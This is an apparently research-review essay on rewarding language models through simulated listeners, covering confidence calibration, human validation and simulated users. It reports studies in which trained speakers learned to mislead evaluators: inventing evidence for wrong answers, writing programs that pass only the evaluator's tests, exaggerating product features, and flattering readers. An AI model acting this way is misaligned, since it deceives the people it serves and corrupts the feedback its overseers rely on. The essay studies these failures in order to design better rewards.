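It made sense to remove the questions that annotators could already answer, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of expressed confidence. But this also removed most of the cases in which someone had an opinion to defend. The annotators gave no first answer, so the study couldn't measure egocentric discounting. A person who is fairly sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney might reject a confident right answer, and *LACIE* has not been tested on such people.

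The study also didn't test the effects of reputation. The annotators didn't learn which answers were right, so they had no reason to lose trust in a teammate who made confident mistakes, or to gain trust in one who admitted ignorance. The trained speaker might do better with people who received feedback, since its confidence was a better guide to its accuracy.

The researchers' screening may have selected annotators who resemble the simulated listener. Candidates first judged four practice answers, two confident and two clearly unsure, and only those with a perfect score could take part. The researchers later used similar items as attention checks and excluded anyone who failed one. This keeps out careless workers, but it could also keep out attentive people who distrust a confident stranger. Even without this screening, five annotators would have been too few to show how much people differ.

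### Rewarding an accurate forecast

An accept-or-reject listener gives a reply that barely passes the same credit as one that sounds certain. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a listener that returns a forecast. Their speaker, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph about a topic. The listener reads it, ignores its own knowledge as far as it can, and gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The main part of the reward is:

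reward = ln(probability the listener gives to the right answer)

One question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, also invented for guns. The trained speaker gave a 50 per cent chance to the Maxim gun and 25 per cent each to the silencer and the machine gun. The right answer is the silencer, so a listener that took these figures at face value would produce a reward of ln 0.25, or −1.39. A speaker trained only to be correct stated flatly that Maxim invented the Maxim machine gun. A listener that took this at face value would give the silencer no chance, making the reward infinitely negative. Band and colleagues avoided this by setting a minimum probability of 0.0001, which gives a reward of −9.21.

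Because the reward is logarithmic, the speaker earns the most on average when it conveys how likely it is to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the speaker's choice is right 60 per cent of the time. If it leads the listener to a forecast of 60 per cent, the average reward is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67. A forecast of 90 per cent gives −0.98 and one of 50 per cent gives −0.69. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. But the rule applies to the simulated listener's forecast, so it benefits people only if they read the speaker's paragraph the same way.

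To teach the speaker to state confidence, Band and colleagues first sampled eight paragraphs on each topic, had Claude summarise them with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared, and trained the speaker on the summaries. Claude also served as the simulated listener, but using it throughout reinforcement learning would have been too expensive, so they trained two smaller models to imitate it. One listed the possible answers and the other gave each a probability. These probabilities did not have to add up to 1, so the speaker could have received a high reward by making several conflicting answers all look likely. A penalty for totals other than 1 prevented this.

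In a test on TriviaQA with human readers, the speaker trained with the simulated listener was much better calibrated than one trained only to be correct, with similar or better accuracy. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a speaker that always sounds certain is overconfident whenever it makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning with the listener also improved on a version that had only learned to state its confidence, which is a more informative result.

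### What the human readers measured

The human validation was much larger than the one for *LACIE*. Annotators read three speakers' paragraphs on each of 1,008 questions, reported how confident each paragraph was in its main answer and judged whether that answer was right. For the two speakers that stated their confidence, human and Claude readings correlated at 0.626 after the full training and 0.618 before reinforcement learning. The annotators agreed more with one another than with the simulated listener, with correlations of 0.886 and 0.719 on a sample of about 5 per cent of the items.

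Even the figures for Claude may be too high. The researchers selected 15 annotators from 117 candidates, then dismissed five whose agreement with Claude had dropped sharply and removed their labels. Those five may well have been careless, but the researchers decided whom to keep partly by agreement with Claude, so the remaining annotators' labels aren't an independent test of how well Claude represents people.

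The appendix also reports a correlation of 0.993 for the speaker trained only to be correct. That speaker doesn't state its confidence, so Band and colleagues assigned every one of its paragraphs a confidence of 1 and compared this with the confidence that people read into the text. The usual correlation formula would divide by zero when one of the quantities is constant, so the figure is presumably some other measure of agreement, such as the average confidence that people reported. It suggests that people read paragraphs without hedges as almost completely certain, but it doesn't show that the simulated listener can follow differences in how people read expressions of confidence.

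This validation also tested how annotators read the paragraph rather than whether they believed it. The researchers gave them the right answer and told them to interpret the paragraph literally. Someone can correctly report that a paragraph gives silencers a 25 per cent chance without adopting that estimate. Band and colleagues note that many of their speaker's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation, and that models might interpret vaguer wording differently from people.

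*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that judge images. The speaker explains which image is better and then makes its choice. A frozen listener reads the explanation without the choice and gives the right image a probability p. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward is:

reward = 0.5 × (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (p − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative)

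An explanation that makes the simulated listener 90 per cent sure of the right image adds 0.2 to the reward, while one that argues convincingly for the wrong image adds nothing. Training with this reward made the speaker more accurate, including on unfamiliar data. The improvement in accuracy doesn't show whether people would find the explanations convincing.

### When approval was the whole reward

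Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained speakers with rewards that did not use the answer key. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a speaker learns to score highly with a reward model fitted to people's judgments. In one task, the speaker chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained to imitate people's evaluations of such arguments, and another was trained on the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site. In a programming task, the reward came from a simple substitute for an evaluator rather than a language model, and it approved any program that passed the two easiest tests.

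The researchers then paid people to judge answers to 250 questions from each task, with higher pay for correct verdicts. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The last two columns of the table show how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the speaker got wrong both before and after training.

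| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated evaluations | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose but correctness barely changed. The speakers learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. In one programming example, the trained speaker's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained speaker's. But the trained speaker's program passed every test the human evaluator wrote, while the untrained speaker's failed the first one.

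The programming reward imitated a human evaluator well. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. But people's verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. A substitute can therefore resemble people closely and still train a speaker to mislead them, because it misses the same errors they do. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the speaker became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

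### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the story task. The reward models were never given the story, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The speaker was given only the beginning of the story during training. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o classified this shortened text as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the speaker chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, as one would expect if it had no way to find the right answer.

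Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general preferences using a newer Llama model, the full stories and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result. They tested only this version and did not repeat the human study.

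*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers shorten text during training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. This is a fair description of many readers, but a weaker defence of shortening the speaker's own copy of the story, which a developer who wanted right answers would try to avoid.

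The criticism mainly concerns why the speakers became misleading. Wen and colleagues' human results still show that people approved more wrong answers after training. But the story task is now better treated as evidence about a narrower situation, in which the speaker can't find the truth and the listener can't check it. The programming result is less vulnerable. Although roughly a third of the problems were too long for the speaker's input limit, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

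The *LACIE* listener also could not check answers, because it never saw them. But *LACIE* combined the listener's verdicts with an answer key, so persuading the listener of something false led to the worst rank instead of the best.

### Asking the listener after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the strongest later test with people, varied when a simulated listener gave its verdict. The speaker was a shop's chatbot that knew the features of three products. Llama 3.1 70B played a customer who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the features only by asking. The customer talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and said which shop had served it better. In one version of the training, it gave this verdict immediately, and in the other it first found out whether its purchase met the requirement.

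For the human study, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B in both ways and recruited 200 people, about 100 for each chatbot. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

Liang and colleagues also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

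| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were equally satisfied with the two chatbots, but the one trained on immediate verdicts led them to much worse decisions. Their first ratings of it had no detectable relationship with how good their decisions were. This chatbot had learned to exaggerate. In one example, a chatbot trained this way recommended the cheapest television as having 8K resolution, although its information didn't specify the resolution.

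This comparison is more informative than the others because the same model played the customer in both versions. Making that model more human might not have prevented the exaggeration, since the people in the study also rated the exaggerating chatbot highly at first. The improvement came from a fact about the outcome that the chatbot couldn't influence.

Liang and colleagues also checked how well the simulated customer matched people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, it preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a simulated customer that agreed with the majority in three-quarters of all scenarios would still have about a 6 per cent chance of matching all ten. Comparing the model with the majority also counts a 16 to 14 split the same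 as a unanimous choice, so we can't tell from this result whether the model reproduces differences between people.

The shopping task was simple as well. Participants spent imaginary money, chose from a short list of questions and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance. They had no earlier opinion about the hidden features, so this study couldn't measure egocentric discounting either. Each person also took part only once, so the study couldn't show how returning a television would affect their trust in the same chatbot the next time, though it would probably make them more suspicious.

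## Where does the reward part from human uptake, and can the gap be corrected?

A simulated listener that responds to confidence much less than people do can still teach a speaker the right lesson, depending on how the reward combines the listener's verdict with the truth.

### A reward based on the annotators' scoring

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained their speaker on ranked pairs, which have no numerical values. The scoring they gave their human annotators fits the same ranking, with +1 for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer, and −1 for accepting a wrong one.

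Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the listener accepts it with probability a. The listener judges only the wording, so a is the same for right and wrong answers. On average, a right answer earns a − 0.5(1 − a) and a wrong one earns (1 − a) − a. Together they give:

expected reward = p(1.5a − 0.5) + (1 − p)(1 − 2a) = (1 − 1.5p) + a(3.5p − 2)

The speaker's wording affects only a, the listener's acceptance rate. The term multiplying a is positive when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent, so the speaker's reward rises with acceptance above that threshold and falls with acceptance below it. If stronger confidence markers always increase acceptance, then for any listener the speaker's best choice is the strongest marker when p is above 4/7 and the weakest when p is below it.

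A listener that responds too little to the markers reduces how much the speaker gains by choosing the best marker, but doesn't change which marker is best. In the trivia game, people relied on answers with strong markers 77 percentage points more often than on answers with weak ones, while the gap for Mistral Small was 32 points. When p is 0.8, switching from a weak marker to a strong one raises the reward by 0.62 with the human gap and by 0.26 with Mistral Small's. When p is 0.3, the same switch lowers the reward by 0.73 and 0.30, respectively.

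The size of the incentive can still matter. If the listener returned random yes-or-no verdicts at these rates, training would need roughly six times as many verdicts from Mistral Small as from people to detect the strong marker's advantage at p = 0.8. Other parts of a reward, such as a penalty for changing the speaker too much, could also outweigh a weak incentive. *LACIE* avoids some of this because it sets its cut-off at the median of the listener's probabilities, so squeezing the probabilities closer together without changing their order would leave every verdict the same.

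Differences between people don't affect this reward either. If 54 out of 100 people always accept a moderate marker and the rest never do, the speaker gets the same reward as if all 100 accepted it 54 per cent of the time.

### Why moderate confidence never wins

The expected reward is linear in a, so one of the extremes is always at least as good as any value in between. The table applies the formula to the human reliance rates from the trivia game, averaged over the five subjects.

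| Chance the answer is right | Strong marker | Moderate marker | Weak marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 55% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.12 |

To maximize this reward, a speaker should sound certain when it is 60 per cent sure but sound as if it is guessing when it is 55 per cent sure. All three markers earn the same reward at exactly 4/7, or about 57 per cent. In theory, training on this reward would produce a speaker that always sounds either certain or as if it is guessing.

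That is enough for readers with exactly these payoffs, who only need to know which side of 57 per cent an answer falls on. It doesn't suit readers with more to lose. If accepting a wrong answer cost 5 points instead of 1, accepting would be worthwhile only above 80 per cent, and a speaker that sounded certain at 60 per cent would mislead them. Even the *LACIE* annotators were told to reject answers that seemed less than 50 per cent likely to be right, although the scoring rewarded rejecting anything below 57 per cent. Their pay didn't depend on their score, so they had little reason to work this out.

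A proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic reward that Band and colleagues used, can favour moderate confidence, because the speaker's expected reward is highest when the listener's forecast matches the speaker's chance of being right. If a listener takes strong, moderate and weak confidence markers to mean 90, 60 and 20 per cent, a speaker that is 60 per cent sure should use the moderate one.

But a proper scoring rule also makes it more important that the listener reads the markers as people do. If the listener took "I'm certain" to mean only 65 per cent, a speaker that was 65 per cent sure would learn to say it, and readers who took it to mean 90 per cent would be badly overconfident. Real differences may be milder. The models that Petridis and colleagues tested read "possible" as more probable than people did, so a speaker trained on such forecasts might use the word when it was about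 50 per cent sure, and people would take it to mean somewhat less. A forecast reward therefore passes the listener's misreadings on to the speaker, though it conveys more than an accept-or-reject reward, which tolerates a listener with the wrong sensitivity.

### What can reverse the incentive

The accept-or-reject reward is less forgiving when its assumptions fail. The effects on training described here are predictions from the formula, not experimental results.

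Qwen 7B did not consistently meet the assumption that stronger markers increase acceptance. When Wang and Hu had it write out its decisions, it relied on answers with moderate markers more often than on those with strong ones in four of the five subjects, including college mathematics, where the rates were 9.2 and 5.2 per cent. At Qwen 7B's average rates, a speaker that is 80 per cent sure would earn about 0.02 more with a moderate marker than with a strong one, but at the human rates it would earn 0.26 less. The reversal is small and might not recur with other questions, since the same model's reliance rose with marker strength on average when Wang and Hu measured its probabilities instead. If the reversal were consistent, preference training could still pick it up, because a ranked pair records only which reply was better, not by how much.

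The formula also assumes that the listener doesn't know the answer. If it does, a stronger marker may increase its acceptance of right answers more than its acceptance of wrong ones. The effect of switching to the stronger marker is then:

change in reward = 1.5p × (rise for right answers) − 2(1 − p) × (rise for wrong answers)

Suppose sounding certain raises the listener's acceptance of right answers by 60 points and of wrong answers by 20, and the speaker is 40 per cent sure. Sounding certain then increases the expected reward by 0.12. If the listener were replaced by readers who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and whose acceptance rises by 77 points for both, it would reduce the expected reward by 0.46. The speaker would learn to sound certain about answers that are more often wrong than right, because the simulated listener catches mistakes that these readers would miss. Removing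 the answer from the text, as *LACIE* did, prevents this but makes the listener a poor match for readers who know something about the subject.

The simulated listener may also overvalue some feature of style. Suppose extra detail raises its acceptance by 30 points and confidence markers raise it by 10, while for people the figures are 5 and 77. The speaker would gain most by adding detail when it was probably right and leaving it out when it was probably wrong. At p = 0.8, the detail would earn 0.24 from the simulated listener but only 0.04 from people, who would have responded much more to a plain "I'm certain". The reward would improve while the speaker told people very little. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues classified a sample of 100 replies by hand and found that the trained speaker gave more detail and hedged more than the untrained one. Their human check didn't separate detail from hedging,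 so it can't show which of them people responded to.

Repeated use can also change which marker is best. Suppose a confident mistake costs the speaker L points in later rewards because the reader trusts it less, while a hesitant mistake costs nothing. With the human gap of 77 points, sounding certain is worthwhile only if:

0.77(3.5p − 2) > (1 − p)L

If L is 1, the threshold rises from 57 to 69 per cent. A speaker that is 60 per cent sure should sound certain to a stranger but not to a regular reader who finds out about its mistakes. The listener's sensitivity now also affects the choice. With Mistral Small's gap, the threshold would be 77 per cent. L may be close to zero for readers who never learn the right answers, since Jones and colleagues detected no effect of an advisor's record on such people.

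### Ratings and actions

The calculations so far use decisions to accept or reject advice. Rewards based on ratings have a further problem, because people can rate one advisor much higher than another and still act the same way.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisors. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, they either discussed the split in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The researchers told them that the lottery was real and which kind of advisor they would have, but only 64 per cent of those who chatted with a person believed that it was one. The donation results were the same when the researchers excluded those who did not.

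People rated the model as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with the model, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues calculated that the results were 2.4 to 5.9 times as likely if the groups did not differ as under the alternative they specified, which is weak to moderate evidence of no effect. The published figures are still compatible with the model's advice having reduced donations by up to about £10.

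The recommendations may explain why the ratings didn't carry over to donations. When advisors suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70 for the model and £35.90 for people. Both groups heard similar advice, so they had little reason to donate different amounts, however much they preferred one advisor. The result therefore doesn't show that convincing advisors never change behaviour. A donation also has no right answer, unlike a trivia question.

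People seem to have rated advisors more favourably for agreeing with them. The model affirmed the person's intentions in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors, and people who found their advisor more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative. A speaker trained on such ratings could learn to agree with readers without becoming any more useful to them.

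Ratings don't err in a consistent direction, which makes them hard to correct. The shoppers in *RLHS* at first gave similar ratings to two chatbots that led them to very different purchases, and Jones and colleagues' participants often followed an advisor they rated as unreliable. Simulating the ratings adds further error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared model ratings with those of 451 people who had role-played customers of an AI service agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations higher than people did, by 18 per cent of the scale overall and by 55 per cent for how human the agent seemed.

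### Should a listener copy human mistakes?

A more humanlike listener isn't always better to train on. If the reward is just the acceptance rate, the speaker always does best with the strongest confidence marker. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, switching from a weak marker to a strong one earns 0.77 with the human gap and 0.32 with Mistral Small's, so the more humanlike listener gives the speaker a stronger incentive to bluff. With the scoring that includes the truth, the same switch loses 0.73 with the human gap and 0.30 with Mistral Small's, so the more humanlike listener gives a stronger incentive to be honest.

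A simulated listener should copy human mistakes if the goal is to estimate how many readers a wrong answer would mislead. A listener that judged well would reject many of the answers that fool people, which would make the speaker look safer than it is. But if the goal is to check whether an answer is right without an answer key, the listener should judge as well as possible. A listener that copied hurried readers would approve the same errors they do, as the simple programming tests did in Wen and colleagues' study.

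To teach a speaker to express confidence, the reward formula needs to include whether an answer is correct and how often people would accept it, preferably from separate sources. Correctness can come from an answer key or a strong checker, but the acceptance rate must come from a listener that responds to wording as people do, including where they respond badly. A perfect judge that ignored tone would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one regardless of phrasing, so the speaker would gain nothing by hedging. With a humanlike listener, the speaker can learn that people will believe a confident mistake, and that it should express doubt when it might be wrong.

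Even this arrangement counts any right answer the listener accepts as a success, whether the speaker persuaded the listener by stating its confidence honestly or by flattery. A faithful listener would reproduce people's weakness for flattery, and the speaker could learn to use flattery to support true answers. A developer who objects would need to penalise flattery separately, because making the listener more accurate would not remove the incentive to flatter.

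### How far are simulated users from real ones?

A developer has to measure a simulated listener's errors before correcting them, and an average can hide most of those errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customers who asked a GPT-4o shop assistant to change orders or return goods. Changing only the model that played the customer shifted the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5.

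The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times the assistant had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from zero to five. This made the average simulated success rate 50 per cent. The average with participants in the United States was similar, at 45.2 per cent, but the human and simulated rates at each level differed by 15.1 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the assistant succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people and never in simulation. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time.

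Some of this gap may come from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They seem to have used the same five attempts to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success. A task that fails five times in a row could well succeed on the sixth attempt with the same simulated customer. A fresh set of simulated runs would show how much this matters. The sorting can't easily explain the differences between groups of people, because it was the same for everyone. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the assistant also succeeded less often (39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6). A reward from a single simulated listener could likewise suit some readers much better than others.

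Comparing one human sample with another shows how much error to expect even from a perfect simulation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored 31 simulated customers on an index that averages six measures of similarity to people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. In the trivia game, Wang and Hu estimated that the average reliance rates of two groups of 50 people would differ by about 2.5 points, compared with Mistral Small's error of 22.5 points.

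Simulated listeners can also be compared with a simple rule that uses the average human reliance rate for each of the three strengths of marker. This rule had an error of 3.2 points in the trivia game, but Wang and Hu fitted it to the same data they scored it on, which gave it an unfair advantage. Still, a developer could get such averages from a small pilot study, and a simulated listener that can't beat them on new data is hard to justify. The rule's main weakness is that it can't handle wording that nobody in the pilot judged.

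Better prompts don't reliably close the gap. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced it for some of the worst-matched groups. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and it became worse at predicting when the agent would succeed. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) compared simulated clicks on web pages and apps with those of 3,431 real participants and found significant differences in 53 per cent of tasks. Personas, step-by-step reasoning and the newer GPT-5.2 didn't solve the problem. The researchers work for a company that sells user testing, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but their finding agrees with the other two studies.

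### Training a listener on human choices

A developer can also train the listener on people's choices. In the best-known attempt, *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people left out of the training. The average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each person's choice, fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which is like raising the typical probability assigned to the actual choice from 56 to 64 per cent. The model also predicted choices better than the original Llama in a familiar game with a new story and in a set of logic problems.

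*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) showed that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. In one of its tasks, a player repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. Players seldom switch, so predicting that they will repeat their last choice is usually right. But a model that uses this rule to make its own choices tends to stay with the same option after the swap. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but adapted less well when it had to continue from its own choices, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a standard model of learning rather than people, but Centaur also departed from human data when it made its own choices in two other tasks.

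One of those tasks was a gambling game on which Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike behaviour, so the two groups disagree about how well Centaur plays alone. This disagreement matters a great deal for a simulated listener that is meant to gain or lose trust in a speaker over time, because it has to build on its own earlier decisions, and matters less for one that judges each answer separately. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) supports this distinction. It attributes Centaur's usefulness in another task partly to the choices being independent and made without feedback, and it recommends turning to human participants as a task moves further from the training data.

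To reproduce differences between people, a model would need many decisions from each person. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which models individuals across several tasks, comes with a public dataset of 261,551 decisions by 591 people. The 49 judge-advisor studies that Helmer and colleagues pooled would be an obvious source of training data on advice, but a model trained on numerical estimates might not learn how people respond to phrases like "I'm pretty sure". The trivia game tested such phrases, but its published record contains no individual choices.

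### Combining human and simulated verdicts

A simulated listener can predict most individual choices correctly and still misestimate what influences those choices. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, a listener could match people's overall acceptance rate but understate the effect of confidence, because it accepts too many hedged answers and too few confident ones.

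Prediction-powered inference corrects for such errors by combining a small set of human responses with a large set of simulated ones. For an average, the estimate is:

human average − λ × (simulated average on the items people judged − simulated average on the other items)

Suppose people accept 85 per cent of 200 confident replies. A simulated listener accepts 45 per cent of the same replies and 48 per cent of 5,000 others like them. If λ is 1, the estimate is 85 − (45 − 48), or 88 per cent. The listener's 40-point error cancels out because the estimate uses only the difference between its two acceptance rates, which suggests that the 200 replies were slightly less acceptable than the rest. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulated verdicts don't help predict the human ones, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will stay close to the human average.

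Adding simulated responses to human ones has produced modest gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This made the estimates as precise as those from at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Another study, which started from 100 human responses, gained up to 14 per cent. For a simple average, a 13 per cent gain with ten simulated responses for each human one implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human responses. Doubling the effective size of the human sample would require a correlation of at least 0.7.

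This method estimates an average, such as how often people accept confident replies, but a training reward must score each reply. Hullman and colleagues also describe a correction that is easier to use here, in which researchers use the human sample to estimate how the listener's error depends on features of the text, then subtract the predicted error from each simulated response. In the trivia game, the correction would need to raise Mistral Small's acceptance rate by about 44 points for strong markers and 21 for moderate ones, and lower it by 2 for weak ones. Under the accept-or-reject reward, this would mainly increase the incentive, since Mistral Small already had the markers in the right order. For Qwen 7B, a similar correction could also restore the order.

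Both methods need human data. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis of such substitutions, likewise concludes that simulated participants should amplify a human sample, not fully replace it. Both methods also assume that the human sample is representative of the texts the simulated listener will judge. Training breaks this assumption because it changes how the speaker writes.

### Testing the trained speaker on people

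A correction estimated before training may no longer work afterwards, because training can widen the gap between the simulated listener and people, as it seems to have done in *LACIE*. A developer therefore needs new human verdicts on the trained speaker's replies, and probably on replies from some intermediate versions.

These checks need not be expensive. If training reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers from 50 to 40 per cent, a developer would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with about 400 wrong answers from each version of the speaker. At the rate Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paid, 800 verdicts would cost about $66 before bonuses and fees. The developer would need somewhat more verdicts if each person judged many answers, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble one another. The sample should also include right answers to show whether people had become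 too suspicious.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. They also advise evaluating a simulator on human data that was not used to improve it. For a listener reward, the human test should include a speaker trained on correctness alone, which *LACIE*'s human check lacked. On a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, *LACIE* training raised the share of truthful answers from 27 to 55 per cent, while training on correctness alone raised it to 39 per cent. However, another model judged those answers.

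Some participants should also give their own answer before seeing the speaker's, so that the test can measure how much they discount advice. Others should use the same speaker repeatedly and learn which of its answers were right. This requires more answers per person, because people have to see enough of them to form an opinion of the speaker, but a test with isolated answers can't detect whether confident mistakes have made people stop listening.
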